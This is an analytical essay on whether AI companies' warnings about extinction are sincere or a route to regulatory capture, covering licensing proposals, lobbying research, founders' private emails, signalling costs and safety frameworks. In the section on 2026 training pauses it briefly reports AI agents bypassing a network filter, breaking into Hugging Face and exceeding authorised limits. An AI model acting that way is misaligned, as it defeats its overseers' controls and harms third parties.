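On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. This proposal did more than any other to start the dispute. Licensed developers would have to undergo independent audits and meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Altman asked the senators not to obstruct smaller companies and open-source projects, and said he was thinking more of future systems than existing ones.

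Two other people testified that day. Gary Marcus, already a critic of the industry, also wanted an agency, along with a safety review like the one for new drugs. Marcus, who plausibly supported regulation on principle (a "Baptist"), therefore wanted much the same thing as a witness who may have stood to gain from it commercially (a "bootlegger"). But Christina Montgomery of IBM, one of the oldest large companies in computing, opposed creating an agency.

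Altman didn't commit to a numerical threshold, and who could have met the requirements depends on where it was set. If the agency had set the threshold above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, nobody would have needed a licence at first. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably have been the first to need one, and all three could have paid for the tests. A much lower threshold would have covered university laboratories and small open-source groups that couldn't have paid for them.

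Companies that start small and grow are a harder case. xAI and Mistral both started in 2023, and a high licensing threshold would have exempted them at first. They would then have needed a licence just as they caught up with OpenAI, and the agency issuing it might have based its standards on OpenAI's existing practices.

The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, included licensing in a legislative framework that September, but Congress never enacted it. Altman's enthusiasm faded. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that he went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in fifteen months. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing their models would be disastrous for America's lead.

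That retreat is evidence against the view that licensing was a long-term plan to shut out rivals, since OpenAI had more rivals in 2025 than in 2023. It doesn't rule out that motive for the original proposal, however, because OpenAI might have wanted licensing while it was comfortably ahead and lost interest once the government turned against regulation.

### What a $5 million rule does

The details of the rules matter. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hire outside auditors, keep safety records and file reports, and that this costs each company $5 million a year, whatever its size.

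| Developer's annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts firms under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million (25% of revenue) | nothing |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (1%) |
| $50 billion | $5 million (0.01%) | $5 million (0.01%) |

A law that covers every developer would probably put the smallest firm out of business and barely affect the largest. A large firm acting cynically could lobby for such a law because it could afford many times its own compliance costs. If the law exempts small firms, the smallest pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over its larger competitors. A warning about catastrophe could help to pass either law, so whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on how the law is designed.

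A developer's position on the exemption also suggests its motive. A developer that wanted to use the law to hurt small rivals would oppose the exemption or ask for a low threshold. One that supports a law covering only itself and a few companies of its own size is not behaving like Stigler's airlines, at least towards start-ups.

Under the exemption, the middle firm still pays a share of its revenue a hundred times as large as the giant's, and a firm earning $499 million has a reason to stop growing. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue would be exempt however powerful its model was. A threshold based on computing power or tested abilities would cover it, but might also cover a small group that gives its models away.

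Some burdens are not financial. Suppose the law also requires developers to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A company that runs its model on its own servers can easily switch it off, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies, however much it earns. LeCun's objection is therefore strongest against duties of this kind, and a revenue exemption would answer it only for developers below the revenue threshold.

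Even a rule that favours large firms may be worth having. Drug testing is easier for big pharmaceutical companies than for small ones, but few people would abolish it for that reason. Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so a rule does not meet their definition merely because it favours large firms.

### The licensing idea returns

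In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers all published plans for outside testing, which Axios compared. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of entering the market. Altman called for an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and make their access to advanced models and markets depend on compliance.

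All three men's plans target the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so they resemble the law with an exemption more than the law that covers everyone. Axios still expected certification to be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts. Altman's plan would give the certifying body the most power over competitors, because a company that failed certification could lose both its markets and its access to other firms' models.

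Some non-conservatives also distrust these plans. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argues that Amodei's later call to "pace the frontier" would create a cartel through a coordinated slowdown, and that the accompanying regulations would strangle new companies. But slowing the leaders would normally help the companies behind them. The proposal would protect Anthropic only if it slowed those companies as well, so this charge too depends on whom the rules cover.

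### What researchers have found

Studies of AI lobbying suggest that strict rules are only one way to capture policy, and perhaps not the main one. Wei, who was a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it applied. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American policy.

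Both doubts are weaker now than when they were raised. One expert said that developers weren't yet trying to keep competitors out through regulation because they hadn't commercialised their products. Since then, Anthropic has found many corporate customers. The other said that barriers to entry made no sense as a motive when training a model cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already kept newcomers out. In 2026, however, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the leading models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). American developers now have a competitor that a strict rule could help exclude.

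More recent evidence also suggests that companies mainly seek weak rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 methods of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that companies or officials used to justify capture, which they sorted into eleven groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles) and that it is red tape (15%). None of the eleven was a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe.

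That is only modest evidence against the idea that fear is the industry's main lobbying tool. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and can't show what caused any policy. Two researchers coded each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they didn't identify any of the same methods before discussing their differences. The 75 articles from the systematic search came from one news agency and covered periods between October 2023 and March 2025, long before the proposals of 2026. The study also covered the whole industry, including companies that rarely warn about anything.

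Warnings could still lead to weak rules if lawmakers decided that only the developers understood the danger. Kayser-Bril thinks this happened in Europe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the warning changed her mind. Other companies were lobbying for a weaker law without mentioning extinction. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then sought an exemption for the company.

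Warnings could help developers most through control over expertise. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other channel. One expert thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Another said a large company might want to turn its existing practices into law, so it would spend little extra while its competitors had to catch up.

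None of this requires bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that officials who know they don't understand a technology turn to those who do, and in AI these are often the dominant companies. A warning increases that dependence, because hardly anyone outside a company can judge the dangers of a model it hasn't released. But developers can also use their expertise to play down the danger. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described executives who opposed regulation by insisting that the people who actually build AI aren't afraid of it.

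*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also accepts that regulatory capture needn't be corrupt, and adds that AI companies may not be the ones who capture the regulator. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies could all lose business to AI, and could use a central regulator to protect themselves.

The testers' independence is a more immediate problem. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The magazine also objects to METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. These ties don't prove that either evaluator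 is biased, but a company that chooses and pays its own examiner has some power over it, even under a strict law. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview before other outsiders could.

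## Whether the people who give the warnings believe them

Evidence about profit can't show whether the warnings are sincere, because a company can profit from a warning that its leaders believe. Better evidence comes from what people said before they had a product, what they wrote in private, and what they gave up.

Employees of AI companies also differ in their beliefs about the risk. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that many of OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. People who call the warnings a marketing stunt doubt that executives fear AI at all. But even if an executive does fear it, that doesn't explain why he thinks his own company should build it.

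### What the founders wrote in private

Sam Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI existed, so the companies did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful.

Private messages are a better test of belief, because a story made up for customers should not appear in messages customers were never meant to see. The best collection comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, which went to trial in California in April 2026. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the charitable mission he had funded.

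On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so someone other than Google should do it first. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the emails that followed. In June Altman proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and in October he suggested a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November Musk wrote that he was willing to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla because, if he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He later donated about $38 million, according to Fortune (2026).

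These emails match what both men were saying in public, but private messages aren't always candid. Altman was asking Musk for money, and the October email that proposed the Safety Board also suggested that Musk commit $100 million. Musk already feared AI, so a founder who didn't might have written to him in much the same way. The emails are better evidence of what Musk believed, because he was the one paying.

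The founders also knew that a noble mission was useful. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people, and Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground".

Brockman's private journal is less likely to have been written to persuade anyone. In 2017, days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Atkins, 2026, *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*). By the trial his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* adds that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie", and that the judge cited the journal when she refused to dismiss the case. The jury nevertheless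 sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

The journal entries show that Brockman wanted to be rich and doubted the honesty of a promise about OpenAI's structure, but not whether he feared AI. In September 2017 he and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, put their deal with Musk at risk by objecting that it could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence). Their objection is hard to explain if they thought the danger was imaginary.

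No founder privately admits in these documents that the danger was invented. Musk's lawyers could have used such an admission, since they argued, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves and failed to prioritise safety. But its absence doesn't prove that none exists, because lawyers choose exhibits that help their side and this case was about a charity's money.

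### Who warns and who doesn't

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, argues that since so few Big Tech leaders warn of extinction, the warnings are not a Big Tech conspiracy. He collected dismissals from others besides Zuckerberg, Huang and Nadella. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. In 2023, a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, and Cook called for regulation without answering the question. Google fits the pattern less well, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that humanity might someday lose control of the technology.

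Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If the story is accurate, at least one head of a large technology company expected the warnings to be bad for business.

Lovely thinks the founders' statements a decade ago were close to what they believed, and that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation later made them speak more cautiously. An employee at one of the leading developers told him that the concern was usually genuine, and claimed to have discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant". Coxon has since said that executives choose sensible phrases for the press and express more fear in private. Both accounts are second-hand, and Lovely's source is anonymous.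 Still, if the companies were exaggerating the danger to sell AI, one would expect insiders to report that executives were more relaxed in private than in public.

A less flattering explanation also fits Altman's record up to 2024. He may have talked about the danger to attract money and researchers while OpenAI was small, then dropped the subject once it had customers. Lovely himself writes that if AI companies ever needed fears of doomsday to lure investors and engineers, they no longer do. But this explanation doesn't account for Altman's louder warnings in 2026.

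### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when a listener should believe someone who has an interest in the listener's decision. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed "cheap talk", which means messages that the speaker can send without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. They showed that cheap talk can carry information when the two sides want similar things, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. If the interests are far enough apart, the listener learns nothing. Developers and the public both want to avoid extinction, so a warning has some value as evidence, but their interests differ more over who should control AI and who should pay for precautions.

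In 1973 Michael Spence explained how an action can be more informative than a statement. In his model, employers can't tell which job applicants are able, but education is less of a burden for able people. If the wage that a degree leads to is worth the effort only for able applicants, only they will get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

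In Spence's model, a signal is informative because it costs one kind of applicant more than the other. A pause in training that costs $100 million reveals little about a company's beliefs if an insincere company would spend that much on its reputation. An action is a credible signal of belief only if it wouldn't be worth the cost to a company that lacked the belief.

An action is stronger evidence of sincerity when sincere firms are many times more likely to take it than insincere ones. In an invented example, an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Halden, the imaginary developer, is sincere. If 90% of sincere firms and 80% of insincere firms would issue a warning, then out of 100 firms of each kind, 170 would warn, and 90 of those would be sincere. Halden's warning therefore raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 90/170, or about 53%. If 50% of sincere firms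 and 10% of insincere firms would cancel a profitable product, cancelling one would instead raise the probability from 50% to 50/60, or about 83%. With a starting probability of 50%, the formula is p / (p + q), where p is the share of sincere firms that would take the action and q is the share of insincere firms that would.

| What Halden does | Sincere firms that would | Insincere firms that would | Probability that Halden is sincere |
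|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Cancels a profitable product | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Has the chance to cancel it but doesn't | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Pauses training after an accident | 90% | 70% | 56% |

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the table shows why the circumstances of an action matter as much as what the company gives up by taking it. Most companies would pause after an accident regardless of what they believed about extinction, so a pause then is hardly better evidence of their beliefs than a speech.

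A company that has settled on a message will keep repeating it, so its later warnings aren't independent of the first. Ten independent warnings would raise the probability to about 76%, but ten from the same company would raise it less.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI interrupted its training at least twice in 2026. In August it halted training of its latest models for two weeks and then resumed under tighter controls, according to Gulf News. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, with no fixed end date. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the September pause to an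 agent that had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the August pause cost, but a rough estimate is possible. The Business Times put the company's revenue that month at more than $40 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. OpenAI kept selling its existing models. If the pause delayed the next model by two weeks, and that model would have raised revenue by 10%, the pause cost about $150 million, or less than half a percent of a year's revenue. The 10% is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it.

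The pause also came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Even a company that dismissed the risk of extinction would have had good reason to pause, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. The September pause has a similar explanation. Both pauses show that OpenAI took its security problems seriously, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders believe about human extinction.

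Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reuters had put its revenue at about $65 billion a year. If the pause delayed the next model by a week, it would cost roughly $125 million under the same assumption about revenue. But this pause also followed break-ins, which Anthropic had disclosed in July, and Anthropic stood to lose less by pausing because OpenAI, its closest rival, had paused too.

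OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. If the model would have raised revenue by a tenth, as assumed earlier, each month without it would cost OpenAI about $330 million. OpenAI also found the problem before it had harmed any customer, so the company could have released the model and hoped that no harm would follow.

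Legal exposure is still a good alternative explanation for withholding the model. If OpenAI had released a model it knew exceeded its authority, and the model had then broken into a hospital, the test results would have damaged the company's case in court. If 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would have withheld the model, an observer who started with even odds would put the probability of sincerity at 67%. That's better evidence than a speech, but the probability is well below the 83% in the example of the cancelled product.

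An action that did not follow a recent accident would be more convincing evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November may come closer to this, though by then Anthropic had shareholders and a reputation for caution to protect.

### The staff letter

In July 2026 more than 1,000 people who work in technology, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. The letter shows that support for slowing down goes well beyond a few chief executives, although most people risked very little by signing it.

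Suppose an employee owns $5 million of her company's shares, and a slowdown would cut their value by a fifth, or $1 million. Suppose also that a letter with 1,000 signatures raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point. The letter then costs her $10,000 on average, but her own signature accounts for only about $10 of that. With so little to lose by signing, she might do it because she is terrified or because her friends have signed.

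The risk to a signatory's career could matter more than her shares, and it depends on where she works. An Anthropic employee was agreeing with her own chief executive. Someone whose employer opposed a slowdown had more to lose, so those signatures are better evidence of belief. The signatories also requested a slowdown that would bind everyone, which would hurt a company much less than stopping alone and could even protect its lead. *Pacing the Frontier* did not follow an accident as directly as the training pauses did, but it required much less sacrifice.

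### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Mills doesn't give the size of his award, but investors expected an enormous valuation when the company listed. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising that valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, although his accusations were aimed at OpenAI as well.

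Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that speaking out against AI companies can also bring rewards, including podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. But Coxon couldn't have counted on more than 100 million people seeing his post, and he gave up the shares whether or not any rewards followed. His resignation is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence about the executives he described, since his account of their private fears depends on his memory and judgement. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the race would do to the company later.

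Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human aims, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*.

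Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported two popular interpretations of Hubinger's warning, that he had made a terrible public relations mistake or that Anthropic was using fear as marketing weeks before it sold shares. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested it was marketing and urged investors to stay away from a company with such values. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interpreted the insiders' warnings as claims that their work was supremely important and needed unprecedented investment, and Serazio thought such warnings could sell AI even if they were sincere.

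Hubinger's warning is hard to explain as marketing, because he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He also gave a similar warning in 2022, when he worked for a little-known nonprofit and had no Anthropic shares to promote, according to a *Washington Post* account in Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*. Big Technology adds that the warnings prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt a share offering.

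Other critics accepted that the fear was real but questioned its basis. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against attacks on his character and thought Coxon's posts revealed what people at the two companies were thinking. But he considered some of the claims speculative and outside Coxon's expertise. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". Hubinger's figure can be an honest report of his opinion and still be a poor estimate of the danger.

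Employees at several companies then agreed with Coxon in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asked why they had waited so long, and whether Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who had written about burning his equity to the ground, would do so once the company's share offering had made it valuable. He may mean the offer, but it is weak evidence of his beliefs until he acts on it, because he gives up nothing by making it.

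### Building what one fears

People who say they believe AI could kill everyone usually justify building it by arguing that someone will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if careful people get there first. Altman made an early version of this argument in his May 2015 email, with Google as the rival. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing similarly that less cautious companies would take over if it paused alone.

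The argument could be right, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careless rival leads and 8% if Halden leads, and that joining the race gives Halden a 30% chance of leading. Joining would then reduce the risk to 10.8%. But another competitor may make everyone hurry. If hurrying adds one percentage point to the risk whoever leads, the total is 11.8%, and joining still helps a little. If it adds two points, the total is 12.8%, and joining increases the risk. Joining helps only if Halden's chance of leading, multiplied by how much safer it is than its rival, exceeds the risk added by hurrying.

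The history of the industry suggests that the hurry matters. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly so that Google wouldn't be first. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and Musk now runs xAI, so Google went from having one serious rival to having several. In January 2018 Musk warned his colleagues that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without "immediate and dramatic action", which suggests that the race wasn't making him more careful. A defender of the developers can reply that the race would have happened anyway, perhaps with worse people in it.

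The companies also can't all be more careful than their rivals. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. He called Anthropic's strategy a "hubristic gamble" and objected to a private company taking it on everyone's behalf. He preferred an agreement between the developers, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc sees a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. If that's right, a developer's support for rules that would also stop its rivals is a better test of the argument than whether it stops by itself.

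Even a sincere developer has a strong incentive to conclude that it should keep building, because the people who decide whether their company is careful enough to lead will become very rich if they decide that it is. Brockman and Sutskever recognised something like this in their email of September 2017. They sincerely cared about who would control AGI, but they confessed that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and had led them to neglect the question.

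The same bias can affect what a sincere executive asks of governments. She may believe that the danger is enormous and that her company's policy is the best protection against it. If a legislature shelves a testing law because it trusts her, the public loses the law whether or not she was sincere.

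## Whether warnings lead to commitments that bind

When a legislature shelves a testing law because it trusts a developer, the public's loss depends on what that developer has promised. If the company's own policy requires it to run the same tests and hold back the same models, the public mainly loses the legal penalty for failing to do so, but it loses everything the law offered if the policy leaves those decisions to the company.

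### A test for a promise

Five questions help to show how far a promise restricts the company that makes it:

1. Does it name an action?
2. Does it set a date, or a trigger such as a test result?
3. Can an outsider check whether the company acted?
4. Can the company change the promise alone?
5. What happens if the company breaks it?

Halden's promise to let outside biologists test each model before release is clear about the action, the timing and the evidence, but Halden can rewrite it alone and faces no penalty for breaking it. The same is true of any voluntary commitment, so these promises differ mainly in how clear they are on those three points.

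Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to "Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clauses that set out who decides.

| Clause, in brief | Action named? | Date or trigger? | Can an outsider check? |
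|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the advisory group | Yes | None | Only if OpenAI publishes the names |
| Leadership provides resources to carry out the framework | Vaguely, with no amount | None | No |
| Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations | Either choice complies | A recommendation | No |
| A board committee oversees those decisions | Vaguely | A decision by Leadership | No |
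| Leadership can decide without the group | No, this is a permission | None | Nothing to check |

The duty to appoint the advisory group is the only one in this passage clear enough for OpenAI to violate. Leadership complies with the clause on recommendations whether it accepts or rejects them, and "oversight" might mean anything from holding a veto to reading a memo. OpenAI is more specific elsewhere in the framework about which capabilities it will test for. The advisory group's recommendations depend on those tests, but this passage allows the chief executive to ignore the recommendations.

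OpenAI can rewrite all five clauses by itself. If it breaks one, it could now be fined under a California law, SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. OpenAI takes in that much about every 13 minutes, based on its August 2026 revenue of more than $40 billion a year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The main problem is that nobody can violate a clause that permits both choices, and a larger fine wouldn't change that.

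Fining companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In the newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, separate from its existing policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will submit one document for the law and a different one "for real".

### What sixteen companies could show

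In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments were meant as a temporary substitute for legal obligations.

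Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators of whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Wang and colleagues ignored press reports and leaks.

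The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with about four (13%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, which is perhaps the commitment most closely connected to catastrophe. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points. Meta's zero is a little less surprising than the others because it was giving away the weights of its Llama models, although the commitment still covered weights it hadn't released.

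Companies whose leaders warn about extinction did well overall, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all in the top six. Meta and Amazon, whose leaders had played down the danger, were also in the top six, as was Microsoft. All six had signed in the first round, belonged to an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, and had plenty of staff to write safety reports. Any of these factors could explain their scores just as well as their leaders' beliefs could, and sixteen companies are too few to separate the explanations.

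The scores also depend on what companies choose to publish. If two companies each did the same 24 of the 30 things, but one published evidence of 21 and the other of only nine, they would score 70% and 30%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. Secrecy about how a company protects its model weights may be sensible, because the details could help someone steal them. The 17% score therefore probably understates what companies do. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway.

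### How specific the safety frameworks are

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of conduct, whereas Coggins and colleagues analysed the text of OpenAI's framework. They used affordance theory, which concerns what an object lets people do with it. In their scale, a policy that "demands" an action makes it unavoidable, one that "requests" it applies weaker pressure, and one that "allows" it only leaves it possible. They compared the framework with 24 categories of AI risk that MIT researchers had compiled from the academic literature.

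Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework does not require an evaluation for any risk. On their reading, it requests some testing in three of the 24 categories and some research in three more, and only allows work on the other 18. OpenAI says it will test for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

That last finding is partly a product of the method, because one of their reasons is that the framework is materially only a PDF file. By that standard, no written policy could demand anything. They also argue that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They point out that OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" ratings, which it said had played no part in its operations. OpenAI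 had already released its o1 model with some Medium ratings, so "allows" would be a fairer word. Their strongest finding, which doesn't depend on the scale, is that OpenAI's chief executive can release still more dangerous models, especially if other developers have done so.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

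The researchers admit that low scores may be natural in a young industry. SaferAI's own Siméon Campos had also helped write the standard they used. So they made a second comparison that doesn't depend on nuclear power stations. A hypothetical company that matched the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies hadn't adopted practices that a competitor had already found workable.

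The largest gap was in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a definition an outsider can't show that a company has accepted too much.

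Both studies examine documents, so neither can measure how careful companies are in practice. A company might take more care than its vague policy requires, or ignore an excellent one. But a vague policy makes it harder for anyone else to find out how careful the company is.

Anthropic's first place and OpenAI's 83.3% somewhat support the view that companies that warn of catastrophic risk also promise more. But 34% is low for a company that thinks its technology could kill everyone.

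### Present harms that the frameworks leave out

OpenAI's framework leaves 18 risk categories optional, including discrimination, toxic content, breaches of privacy, misinformation, fraud, unsafe reliance on AI and worse jobs. OpenAI included only risks that it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Fraud is plausible and measurable but not new, and a chatbot that harms one vulnerable user would fall far short of the severity criterion, which refers to harms such as thousands of deaths. Stelling and colleagues similarly found that frameworks concentrate on predefined risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

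Companies address some harms outside their catastrophe policies. OpenAI calls the framework one component of its "safety stack", and the 2023 White House commitments covered discrimination, privacy and the protection of children. A separate White House set from 2024 dealt with sexual deepfakes, and Wang and colleagues thought it better designed in some respects. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had misused Claude for fraud and other purposes, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

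Developers also publish usage policies that forbid customers from committing fraud or making sexual images of people without their consent. These policies mostly restrict the customer. They let the company close an account, but they rarely commit the company to measuring how often such harm occurs or to withdrawing a model if the harm becomes too common. Job loss is even harder to cover in a usage policy, because a customer who replaces staff with Claude is using the product as intended.

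### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a promise with a much clearer trigger. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the policy's safety requirements. Anthropic itself would judge whether that had happened.

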